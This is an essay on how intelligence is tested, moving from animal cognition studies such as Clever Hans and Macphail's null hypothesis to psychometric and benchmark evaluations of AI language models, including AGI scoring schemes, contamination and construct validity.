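*Validity of Cognitive Tests for Non-human Animals* (Schubiger, Fichtel and Burkart, 2020) sets three preconditions for testing animals: they must be able to perceive the objects, be able to handle the apparatus, and want to take part. Most male marmosets, for example, are red-green colour-blind, so researchers give them yellow and blue objects. Researchers can check for boredom by repeating an easy question at the end of the session. Marmosets did worse on such a question after a long memory test than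 before it, so some of their errors during the test may not have been failures of memory.

### Clever Hans

The most famous misleading success is Clever Hans, a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, had spent years teaching him arithmetic. Hans answered questions by tapping his hoof, and seemed able to add, work with fractions and tell the date. He also answered strangers when von Osten was away, and a committee of experts found no trickery.

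The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then changed one thing at a time. In some trials, the questioner didn't know the answer. For example, two people each whispered a number to Hans and asked him for the sum, so neither knew the answer. In other trials, Hans wore blinkers and couldn't see the questioner. He nearly always answered wrong in both kinds of trial.

Pfungst worked out what Hans was doing by watching the questioners. After asking a question, they leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began tapping. When he reached the right number, they relaxed and raised their heads slightly, and he stopped. Pfungst could start and stop the tapping by making these movements on purpose. He then took the horse's place and could usually tell what number people were thinking of from the same movements, which they didn't know they were making.

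Hans was good at reading people's movements, and von Osten sincerely mistook this for an ability to do arithmetic. Since then, careful experimenters have made sure that whoever is with the animal doesn't know the answer or can't be seen.

### Morgan's canon and the opposite mistake

In 1894, the British psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan proposed a rule against overestimating animals. Morgan's canon says that you shouldn't explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental ability if a lower one is enough. His terrier, Tony, could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had seen him learn to do it. Tony used to push his head through the railings at various places to look at the road, happened to lift the latch, and took weeks to get quick at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have thought Tony understood latches.

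The canon would have been good advice for von Osten, but applying it requires knowing which abilities are lower, and this isn't always clear. *Are There Differences in “Intelligence” Between Nonhuman Species?* (Colombo and Scarf, 2020) mentions two models of what animals do when they are unsure of an answer. One is based on rewards and the other on the animal's awareness of its uncertainty, but they are mathematically the same.

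It is also a mistake to deny an animal an ability it has. De Waal called this "anthropodenial", and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one form, in which researchers hold nonhumans to standards that people wouldn't meet. The philosopher Cameron Buckner criticised animal research for this in 2013, and called comparing animals with an exaggerated picture of human thought "anthropofabulation". Suppose a chimpanzee takes only the food that a rival can't see. A sceptic may say that it is responding to the direction of the rival's head without understanding what the rival sees. But people also use head direction to judge what others can see, and nobody concludes from this that they don't understand seeing.

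The primatologist Christophe Boesch objected to a similar double standard in research on culture. As *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars* reports, he pointed out that nobody requires differences between human cultures to come only from imitation or teaching.

Researchers who test apes for an ability should give people the same test and score them in the same way. If competent adults fail it, researchers shouldn't use it to conclude that apes lack the ability. The adults' failure wouldn't show that apes have the ability, though, because the test may simply be a bad one.

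### Are other vertebrates equally intelligent?

In *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, the psychologist Euan Macphail (1987) argued that non-human vertebrates do not differ in intelligence, in either kind or degree. On this view, a goldfish is as intelligent as a chimpanzee, and people are more intelligent than both because they have language. Macphail had reviewed the experiments on animal learning and thought he could explain every apparent difference by "contextual variables" that made the tests unfair, such as hunger, eyesight or how much the animal liked the reward.

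His best example is the goldfish. When rats that had been running for 256 food pellets suddenly got only 16, they slowed to below the speed of rats that had always got 16. Goldfish that went from 40 worms to 4 kept swimming at the same speed. Morton Bitterman, who ran the goldfish experiment with a colleague, concluded that rats form expectations and fish don't. But Bitterman later found that goldfish can learn to associate a colour with a line they have seen on it, which is the same kind of association that an expectation requires. And rats don't always react so strongly. When they run for sugar water and the experimenter makes it weaker, for instance, they don't become slower than rats that have always had the weaker kind.

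Macphail also cited two reports that goldfish do react to smaller rewards, but said the findings needed careful replication. One of the researchers was Stephen Breuning, a psychologist later found to have fabricated results in other work.

Researchers can rule out a contextual variable by varying it. If a species fails a task when slightly hungry, very hungry and everything in between, hunger probably isn't the reason. The same must be done for the reward, the apparatus and the training. Nobody has a complete list of what might matter, so a defender of Macphail's null hypothesis can always suggest another variable. In *Overcoming contextual variables, negative results, and Macphail's null hypothesis*, Thomas also objected that Macphail would accept a difference only after repeated reports of failure, although journals rarely publish failures.

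Two other features make the hypothesis harder to disprove. Macphail treated equality as the default, so the hypothesis stands if noisy tests miss a real difference. He also didn't count specialised skills as intelligence. If a songbird learns songs and another bird can't, but they do equally well on laboratory tests, he would call them equally intelligent.

Still, his caution has paid off several times. When pigeons did worse than rats in a maze with several arms, he advised waiting, and other researchers soon got pigeons to do as well as the rats by making small changes to the maze and the training. Colombo and Scarf describe a similar case. An animal sees a shape, then has to choose the same shape from a pair. If it has learned the general rule "choose the one that matches", it should succeed with new shapes straight away. Pigeons seemed unable to learn this rule until researchers made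 two changes:

- The pigeons had to peck the first shape 20 times before the pair appeared, which made them treat it as something to match.
- They trained with three shapes instead of two. Two shapes give only 4 possible displays, which a pigeon can memorise, but three give 12.

With both changes, pigeons did as well as monkeys, but monkeys had needed only one response to the first shape and two training shapes. Colombo and Scarf conclude that vertebrates differ in degree but not in kind, mainly in how favorable the conditions must be for them to succeed. This seems a good answer to Macphail, since an animal that can use a rule only after special training is less flexible than one that doesn't need it. Part of the difference may come from the equipment, though, because humans design it and, as primates, may make it better suited to monkeys than to pigeons.

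The claim that there are no differences in kind is more doubtful. Monkeys and pigeons can both learn to touch five pictures, A to E, in order. When monkeys then see only two of the pictures, they take longer to get from B to D than from C to D, as if they were running through the list. Pigeons show no such delay. Later tests showed that pigeons also know B comes before D, but they may know it in a different way. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of research on birds, concludes that species vary in intelligence.

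### Apes and children on the same tests

*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) compared 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half on 16 kinds of task, ten about the physical world and six about the social world. The children were too young to have learned reading or mathematics.

| Percentage correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
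|---|---|---|---|
| **All physical tasks** | 68 | 68 | 59 |
| Tracking food when its hiding place moves | 57 | 70 | 47 |
| Using a stick to reach food | 23 | 74 | 38 |
| Working out from a noise where food is | 85 | 61 | 56 |
| **All social tasks** | 74 | 36 | 33 |
| Learning a solution by watching someone | 86 | 10 | 7 |
| Following someone's gaze | 45 | 22 | 17 |
| Pointing to get hidden food | 72 | 74 | 73 |

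Overall, the children were ahead only on the social tasks, whereas greater general intelligence should have put them ahead on the physical tasks too. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from one another. They also mention that humans may specialise in understanding unseen causes, including other people's thoughts, because the children did better on several physical tasks that involved hidden causes.

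The size of the social gap depends heavily on one task, learning by watching. That task alone makes up one of the three parts that are averaged to give the overall social score. Without it, the children's average falls to about 69 percent and the chimpanzees' rises to about 49 percent, which cuts the gap from 38 points to 20.

In *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017) make a more serious objection to such comparisons. Upbringing could explain the difference, since European children grow up with European social habits and captive apes mostly don't. In Herrmann's study the experimenter was always human, and each child had a parent in the room. Herrmann and colleagues reply that their apes had grown up in close contact with people and were bolder than the children during testing. But they also note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks and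 better on social ones. This suggests that social tasks involving a human partly measure how readily an animal attends to people.

Other species' results raise further doubts about the tests. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012), in *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, found that macaques and baboons did about as well as apes. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* found the same for ravens, except on the spatial tasks. That exception is odd, because ravens live by hiding food and finding it again. Parrots did poorly on everything. They may be much less intelligent than ravens, but it seems at least as likely that the tests suited them poorly.

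### Self-control in 36 species

*The comparative science of “self-control”* describes a larger comparison, in which Evan MacLean and colleagues tested 567 animals from 36 species in 2014 using just two tasks. In the first, an animal repeatedly found food in one place, then watched the experimenter move it to another. Looking in the old place counted as an error. In the second, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The experimenter then swapped the cylinder for a transparent one, and the animal had to reach around to the end instead of bumping into the side.

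Species with larger brains did better, and absolute brain size was the best predictor of success. The size of a species' social groups predicted little. But the study included very few birds. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* reports that all three birds matched great apes on the cylinder task, although a raven's brain weighs about 15 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400. Great tits, which are much smaller, also did well, according to *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird*.

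The first task has problems too. *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reanalysed MacLean's data and found that only monkeys and apes did better than chance, and that brain size was related to scores only within that group. The reanalysis takes this as evidence that only monkeys and apes have this kind of self-control, but it included just three bird species, too few to say much about birds.

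It is also unclear how much self-control the cylinder task involves. An animal that has lived with glass or clear plastic has an advantage. *Are parrots poor at motor self-regulation* discusses whether the task is a poor measure for parrots, which can wait a long time for better food in other experiments.

### Do animals have a general factor?

Researchers have looked for something like *g* in animals in two ways. They can ask whether individuals within a species, such as mice, that do well on one task also do well on others, or they can ask the same about whole species. The two questions can have different answers. If all chimpanzees were equally able, there would be no *g* among chimpanzees, but they might still do better than lemurs on every task. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017) reviews research on both questions.

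Primate species do seem to follow a general pattern. Schubiger and colleagues report that overall scores are lowest in lemurs and their relatives and highest in great apes, and that brain size predicts these scores. However, lemurs have clumsier hands and weaker colour vision, which could lower their scores on many tasks at once.

Within species, Burkart and colleagues found the evidence consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates, but said that it needed further checks, especially in primates. In mice, a general factor accounts for 23 to 44 percent of the variation in scores, according to *A Modular Mind?*, compared with about 40 percent in people. This sounds like strong evidence, but such percentages are easy to get with few tasks. If *k* tasks all correlate at *r*, the first factor (strictly, the first principal component) accounts for this share of the variation:

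(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) / *k*

With five unrelated tasks, the share is already 20 percent. If you test only 20 animals, chance correlations will typically raise it to about 35 percent.

Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tests. The average was about 0.19, well below what is typical for the subtests of an IQ test, and they considered this fairly weak support for general intelligence in animals. But animal tests are often unreliable, which lowers correlations. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, the true average would be about 0.38.

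Bias can also exaggerate the evidence for general intelligence. A bold, hungry mouse may do well on every task without being cleverer than a timid one. *General cognitive performance declines with female age* notes that if all the tasks depend on learning associations, that one ability could produce the whole general factor. *A Modular Mind?* compared individuals from seven primate species on 17 tasks and found that differences between individuals mattered very little.

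Even strong evidence for *g* in mice wouldn't settle whether mice have general intelligence in the ordinary sense. Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, call general intelligence a statistical abstraction rather than a mental trait. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that *g* describes a population, not the range of problems one individual can solve. A species might therefore have no *g* even if all its members were good at everything.

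### Insects, octopuses and slime moulds

Burkart and colleagues use the digging wasp as an example of behaviour that only looks intelligent. The wasp measures its burrow before putting prey inside, but if interrupted, it restarts the whole sequence.

Other insects are more flexible. In 2016 researchers in London gave bumblebees a version of the gibbons' problem, where they had to pull a string to get an artificial flower out from under a clear sheet. Hardly any worked it out alone, but many learned with step-by-step training, and others learned by watching a trained bee. The researchers thought that trial and error and simple associations could explain this. By Morgan's canon, we should prefer that explanation for the bees, but then we shouldn't take string-pulling alone as proof of insight in an ape.

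An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, so it isn't obvious that a test of its intelligence measures one central mind. In 2011, researchers tested whether the brain could direct an arm by sight by having octopuses put a single arm through a transparent maze to reach food they could see. Most learned to do it. Cuttlefish, close relatives of octopuses, have waited up to about two minutes for a better meal, so this kind of self-control isn't limited to vertebrates.

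The slime mould *Physarum* has no neurons. In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let one fill a maze and put food at two points. It withdrew from the dead ends until only a tube along the shortest route between the food remained. The tubes that carry the most fluid grow thicker and the others shrink, which solves the problem without anything like a plan. Unlike Hans's arithmetic, this ability doesn't depend on cues from an experimenter. But being able to find short routes doesn't give the slime mould a place on a scale with ravens and chimpanzees, which can learn to do many unrelated things.

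## Human intelligence tests given to machines

Unlike a raven or an octopus, a language model can read the questions in an intelligence test and answer them in words, which makes it possible to give a model and a person the same test and compare their scores. But psychologists validated these tests on people, so a machine's score may be far less informative than a person's.

In a digit span test, most adults can repeat about seven digits, because they can hold only a few things in mind at once. Adults with longer spans also tend to be better at reasoning, perhaps partly because solving a puzzle requires keeping several things in mind. So someone who repeats nine digits is probably a bit better than average at reasoning too.

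A language model has no such trouble with short strings, because the digits stay available in the text it is processing while it produces its answer. If people could write the digits down and read them back in the same way, nearly everyone would get a perfect score, and the examiner would learn nothing about their reasoning.

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and 32 co-authors, graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both got full marks for working memory with text, which covers tasks such as adding a number to a short list and then reversing the list. In reasoning, GPT-4 got 0 points out of 10 and GPT-5 got 7, a difference that the text memory scores alone would not have shown.

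### IQ scores for chatbots

The journalist Maxim Lott has given IQ tests to many chatbots. In April 2025, one of them, OpenAI's o3, scored 136 on a public test from Mensa Norway. Taken literally, that score is higher than those of about 99 percent of people.

This may be an accurate comparison of puzzle-solving, but a high IQ is interesting mainly because of the other abilities that come with it in people. Someone with an IQ of 136 can almost certainly learn a new card game and remember how to play it a week later. GPT-5, which came out a few months after o3, scored 0 out of 10 for storing new memories in Hendrycks's grading.

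Joseph Chen points out that publishers calculate IQ from the scores of human test-takers, and thinks the usual objections to IQ are more serious when people apply it to AI. One difficulty is that the same answers give different IQs at different ages. A chatbot has no comparable age, so the tester has to pick one.

A fair comparison would also need measurement invariance, which means that a person and a model with the same ability would have the same expected score. Digit span fails this condition. Nobody knows whether most other tasks meet it, because researchers can't check until they have some idea of what "the same ability" would be in a machine.

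Abilities that correlate in people may not correlate in machines. Researchers have found such differences on ability tests and on personality and attitude questionnaires. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models' answers did not group together the way people's answers do. If ten questions all reflect one trait in people but not in models, a model's total score on them doesn't mean much.

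### Questions the model has already seen

Pearson can keep its questions secret, but AI developers train their models on a large part of the public internet, which includes many test questions and their answers. This is called contamination. Suppose a model can solve half of the questions in a 100-question test and has also memorised the answers to a random 30 of them. It will get those 30 right and half of the other 70, so it will score 65 instead of 50.

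Lott also gave o3 a test that had never been online, and its IQ score fell from 136 on the public test to 116. The tests may differ in other ways, but you might expect a drop of roughly this size if the model had been trained on the public test or many puzzles like it.

Contamination need not involve cheating, but developers do have a strong incentive to get high scores. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, describe two well-known cases:

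- OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath, the set of difficult mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise o3. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which made the benchmark, kept the arrangement quiet until the announcement. OpenAI had promised not to train on the problems, but only verbally.
- Meta reported impressive results for its Llama 4 models in 2025. Yann LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

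In the first case, outsiders had to take OpenAI's word that it had not trained on the problems, though the case does not show that it did. Developers can also raise a score by training on examples that closely resemble the actual questions.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest rephrasing the questions to see whether the model still gets them right. This check is useful, but its results can be hard to interpret. One Useful Thing's *On Jagged AGI* mentions research in which scores changed dramatically depending on how the researchers phrased a question. A model that fails a reworded question may therefore have memorised the original, or it may just be sensitive to wording. Testers can partly separate the two by rewording new questions as well, because a model that has only memorised should show a larger drop in score on the old ones.

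### An AGI score from the CHC model

*A Definition of AGI* is the most thorough attempt to apply human psychometrics to AI. Its co-authors include Kevin McGrew, who helped create the CHC model, and Gary Marcus. To test whether an AI matches a well-educated adult, they wrote tasks for ten of the broad abilities in the CHC model. They started from a list of 16 abilities and left out six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, according to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026). Each ability tested is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

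| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving knowledge accurately and fluently | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

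The scores are very uneven. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for remembering a grocery list from one day to the next. Hendrycks and his co-authors warn that developers can hide such gaps, for example by giving the model a huge amount of text at the start of each session so that it seems to remember the project it is working on. This gets expensive, and the paper argues that it won't work for tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience.

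The total depends on the weights, and the paper's only argument for equal weights is that they reward breadth. GPT-5 would score 66 percent if knowledge, literacy and mathematics counted double, and 49 percent if working memory, memory storage and speed did instead. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes a broader version of this complaint. The CHC model is an established theory that nobody can quietly rewrite to suit an AI company, but people who apply it to machines still have to choose the weights, the adapted tasks and how to combine the scores.

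Adding up the scores also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. The paper itself says that a system with a total of 90 and no long-term memory would be badly impaired, and recommends reporting the whole profile. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries to fix the total instead, using a more general kind of average:

average = ((*x*<sub>1</sub><sup>*p*</sup> + … + *x*<sub>10</sub><sup>*p*</sup>) / 10)<sup>1/*p*</sup>

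Here each *x* is the score on one ability as a percentage. When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average, 57 for GPT-5 and 27 for GPT-4. A lower *p* makes weak abilities matter more. When *p* is 0.5, GPT-5 gets about 49 and GPT-4 about 15. As *p* approaches 0, both fall to 0 because neither can store memories. That seems too harsh, since GPT-5 is much more capable than GPT-4. The coherence measure averages these results over a range of *p* and gives GPT-5 about 24 percent.

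I don't think there is one correct value of *p* for every purpose, as there is for the boiling point of a liquid.

 A translation program can manage without remembering last week, but an assistant that works with you for months can't.

The official scores are old. In August 2026 the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* was still using the 2025 figures in November. Newer models would presumably score higher, but not in mathematics, where GPT-5 already had full marks, so Astra's near-perfect result on FrontierMath couldn't add any points. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, give a 50 percent chance that a model will score at least 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2030. Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, has since become more confident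 in this forecast.

### DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing actual adults, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors decided for themselves what a well-educated adult could do. The framework, developed at Google DeepMind, has eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

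Testers would give an AI system a wide range of private tasks for each faculty. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a representative sample of adults who had at least finished secondary school, and calculate the percentage of them that the system beats on each faculty. The resulting profile has ten numbers and no total, so nobody has to choose weights for the faculties.

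One possible milestone is for a system to beat the median person on all ten faculties. Only about one person in 1,000 would meet it if the faculties were unrelated, and about one in 11 if every pair correlated at 0.5. A system could therefore miss the milestone and still have a better profile than most people.

Speed is not one of the ten, because a model's speed depends partly on its hardware and network connection. Burnell and colleagues would measure it separately, which seems more sensible than giving it the same weight as reasoning.

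But human baselines don't solve the problem with digit span. A system might beat 99 percent of people on a memory task for reasons unrelated to why some people beat others. Using many different tasks for each faculty should help. Burnell and colleagues also accept that some human faculties may not matter for machines, and that machines may have abilities people lack. A profile of human faculties would miss those abilities.

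They want testers to assess the whole system, including its tools, because that is what people will use. They admit the odd consequence that a model becomes more intelligent when someone builds a better harness around it, as if handing a person a calculator made them more intelligent.

So far this is mostly a plan. Good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce, and many existing benchmarks are public. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI* announced a contest to design tests for five of the abilities.

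### A general factor in AI models

Other researchers have looked for a positive manifold in AI. The best-known early study, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac's *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), covered 591 models and 12 benchmarks. A general factor accounted for 66 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 40 to 50 percent in people. Ilić and Gignac declined to call this factor artificial general intelligence, partly because their tests covered a narrower range than a good intelligence test does.

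Newer studies have found even stronger factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 percent for 156 models on 10 benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute found 90 percent for 19 models on five benchmarks.

These figures don't mean that AI models have more general intelligence than people. Newer models do better than older ones at nearly everything, which produces a large general factor. Tests given to children aged 4 to 14 would also produce a very large one if you ignored their ages, because older children do better at everything. When Krakauer adjusted for release dates, the figure fell from 90 to 77 percent. That still corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71 between benchmarks, so a model that does well on one benchmark compared with others released around the same time usually does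 well on the rest.

This could reflect a general ability, but there are more ordinary explanations. Developers with more money can train larger models on more data, which helps with most tasks. Developers also train on much of the same text and try to do well on the same famous benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ilić and Gignac's models came from a public leaderboard, where many models were modified versions of the same few originals. The 591 models are therefore not independent samples, which makes it harder to generalise from them.

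As with people, correlations can't show which explanation is right. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which uses the same methods, calls the analogy with human testing "mathematical (rather than cognitive)". But researchers can do experiments on models they could never do on children. They could train two copies of a model identically, except that one gets far more mathematics, and see whether that copy also does better at unrelated tasks. The result would be much better evidence about generality than another factor analysis.

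Krakauer thinks that the general factor is weakening as models specialise. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 percent of the variation among models released in the year to March 2024, but only 64 percent among those released after September 2024. The second group contained only four models, so this is weak evidence. He also found that most correlations between benchmarks turned negative once he removed the general factor, averaging −0.24. But removing the main component from five tests that depend on it about equally automatically produces an average of about −0.25, so this result doesn't show that models trade one ability for another.

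### What do benchmarks measure?

Most AI benchmarks don't come from intelligence tests, but their names often suggest that they measure something similar, such as reasoning. Developers have done little to show that they do. In 2025 Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. Branford and Kraft report that more than half had a disputed definition of what they were meant to measure or none, and slightly less than half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

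Some benchmarks have simpler faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten benchmarks for AI agents that found flawed tasks in seven. In one benchmark, a program that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. This can happen when the right response is to refuse a request, because doing nothing also leaves the records unchanged. Caban also describes tests in which another AI plays the customer. An agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which AI played this role.

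Better tasks would fix these faults, but researchers would still lack a clear idea of what a benchmark measures. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, argues that they should go back to Cronbach and Meehl's account of validity. Borsboom's account would require them to show that reasoning exists inside a model and causes its scores, and so far researchers have mostly traced much narrower things, such as how a model does addition. Messick's account requires them to justify the conclusions they draw from a score, but offers little help in deciding what reasoning is.

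Freiesleben proposes that researchers first write down how reasoning should relate to particular tasks, such as continuing the sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, and to other abilities, such as working memory. They would then build the test and check whether the predictions hold. Psychologists struggle to do this thoroughly because people get tired and leave, whereas a model can take hundreds of tests.

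Freiesleben would start with the CHC model, so that "reasoning" keeps roughly its usual meaning, and revise the network if AI models turn out to differ from humans. The digit span example suggests that researchers would need to revise it quite soon. After enough revision, the network might no longer describe anything that people would call reasoning. That would be useful to know, and a single benchmark score could not show it.

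Others would rather design tests for AI from the start. One Useful Thing complains that tests of intelligence, creativity and empathy were never very good and were designed for humans. Tests designed for models can target their particular weaknesses, such as failing a question after a trivial change in wording, which makers of human tests have little reason to check for. But a test without human scores can't show how a model compares with people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* takes a middle course. Since existing benchmarks mostly measure the same general factor, it argues for adding tests of distinct, basic abilities.

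### Benchmark scores and real work

Employers used ability tests for decades without settling what the tests measure. People who use AI could treat benchmarks the same way, since they mostly want to know which model will do their work well.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Astra averaged 65 percent on these tasks, 17 points below Fable. None of the models met the standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data center.

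In the research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and relied on their first attempts. They had trouble picking out the most important findings, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Most benchmarks would not detect these faults, because answering a question with one correct answer doesn't require deciding what matters. But the tasks came from a single organisation, so another employer might find a smaller gap or even prefer Astra.

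Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, explains why a high test score may not carry over to real use. A law firm, for example, uses a product built around a model, and lawyers check the output. Test results for the model alone are not evidence about the product, and testing the product doesn't show how many mistakes the lawyers will catch. Some companies advertised that the way they had built their legal research tools prevented made-up answers, but researchers who tested the tools found such answers in more than 17 percent of queries.

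A benchmark can still be useful without measuring a single, well-defined ability. Reynolds accepts that a combined score might predict something people care about, provided someone tests whether it does. Some evidence suggests that it can. Epoch's capability scores correlate closely with how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete, and because the general factor is strong, a model's results on a few benchmarks predict its results on others well. Branford and Kraft's verdict that many benchmarks are "largely useless" therefore seems too strong, at least for telling good models from bad ones.

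Epoch's result is compatible with this defence because Fable and Astra are both among the best models. Restriction of range applies here as it does in hiring, so benchmark scores should predict less among models that all score highly. If an index correlates at 0.9 with the quality of real work across all models, the correlation would be about 0.38 in a group of top models whose scores vary only a fifth as much.

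The scores of top models are also too uncertain to rank them precisely. *From Good Starts to Optimal Inference* (2026) analysed the answers of 5,055 models to 858 questions and extracted three separate abilities. For each ability, any of the five highest-scoring models could have been the best, and many of the plausible ranges of rank spanned dozens or hundreds of places.

Benchmarks are only partly comparable to hiring tests, because few job applicants have read the answers beforehand or spent months practising for one particular test. The more developers train for a benchmark, the less you can rely on it to predict the next model's real work as well as it did for earlier models. A company choosing among leading models would do better to use benchmarks to make a shortlist, then test each model on a sample of the company's work and have someone who knows the job grade the results.

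## A measure defined for any agent

People chose the tasks in every test described so far, and anyone who disagrees with the choice can reject the scores. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who collected the 70 or so definitions of intelligence, tried to avoid choosing tasks by defining intelligence as average success across every task a computer could set. Their definition assumes that something can be good at tasks in general, which some researchers deny.

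"General" can mean different things. Most people are general in the modest sense that they can learn many unrelated skills, such as cooking, chess and law. A system might also be general in principle, if it could learn anything computable given unlimited time and memory. In the most demanding sense, a general system would do well at every possible task, which mathematicians have proved is impossible.

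### No free lunch

Suppose two closed boxes each contain a 0 or a 1, and you want to find a 1 by opening as few boxes as possible. There are four ways to fill the boxes, and each is a function from two inputs to 0 or 1.

| Box 1 | Box 2 | Boxes opened if you start with box 1 | Boxes opened if you start with box 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 (no 1 to find) | 2 (no 1 to find) |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
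| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Average** | | **1.5** | **1.5** |

Neither order is better on average. In 1997 David Wolpert and William Macready proved that this holds for any number of boxes and any method of searching, even one that uses earlier results to choose where to look next. Their result is called the no-free-lunch theorem.

Under the theorem, learning from experience doesn't help. Suppose there are 20 boxes, each holding a 0 or a 1, which gives about a million ways to fill them. You open the first 19 and find 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, alternating throughout. Only two fillings match, one with a 1 in the last box and one with a 0. Both count equally under the theorem, so the pattern doesn't help you predict what is in the last box.

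In the real world, patterns usually continue. If one bush has edible berries, similar bushes usually do too, and a stone that fell yesterday will fall today. A learner that expects patterns to continue will therefore do well at many tasks, although it would do badly in a world where patterns usually broke. The theorem rules out a method that is best in every conceivable world, but we only need intelligence to work in worlds with patterns.

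### Is human intelligence general?

In December 2025 two of the best-known people in AI argued about this in public. Yann LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" (The Decoder, *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*). He thinks human intelligence is highly specialised and only seems general to us. His example was chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory. He had made the same point more mildly in a talk in Paris, calling AGI "kind of a misnomer" (Language Log, *AMI not AGI?*).

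Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he said the human brain is approximately a Turing machine, the mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, so it could in theory learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. He also found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess.

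LeCun and three colleagues answered two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They say that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people have limited time, memory and attention, and can handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". They also argue that a system with a fixed amount of energy will do better by using it on a few tasks than by spreading it over infinitely many.

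Neither side's main argument seems very strong. As Deutsch accepts, being able to run any program isn't enough, because a laptop can do it. On the other hand, nearly all the problems outside Goldfeder and colleagues' "tiny sliver" are like the random fillings of the 20 boxes. Nobody could learn them except by memorising, and nobody would want to. The argument about energy assumes that learning one task doesn't help with others, but a child who learns to read can then learn history and chemistry from books.

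Chess is a better argument for LeCun because it is full of regularities and people are much worse at it than machines. It shows that people can be general in the modest sense without being especially good at everything they learn. LeCun could accept this, since his paper says people can quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things". Much of the dispute is therefore about the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues reply that the word matters when it names the goal of a field, because researchers who think of humans as general may settle for imitating them.

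Another proposed goal is an AI that can learn to exceed humans at anything important that humans can do, and can also do useful things humans can't. This definition avoids the word "general", but somebody has to decide which tasks are important.

The dispute also wasn't about how close AI was to human level. In January 2026, Hassabis said at Davos that AI systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026).

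### Universal intelligence, term by term

The phrase "universal intelligence" comes from Legg and Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), they turn their informal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula.

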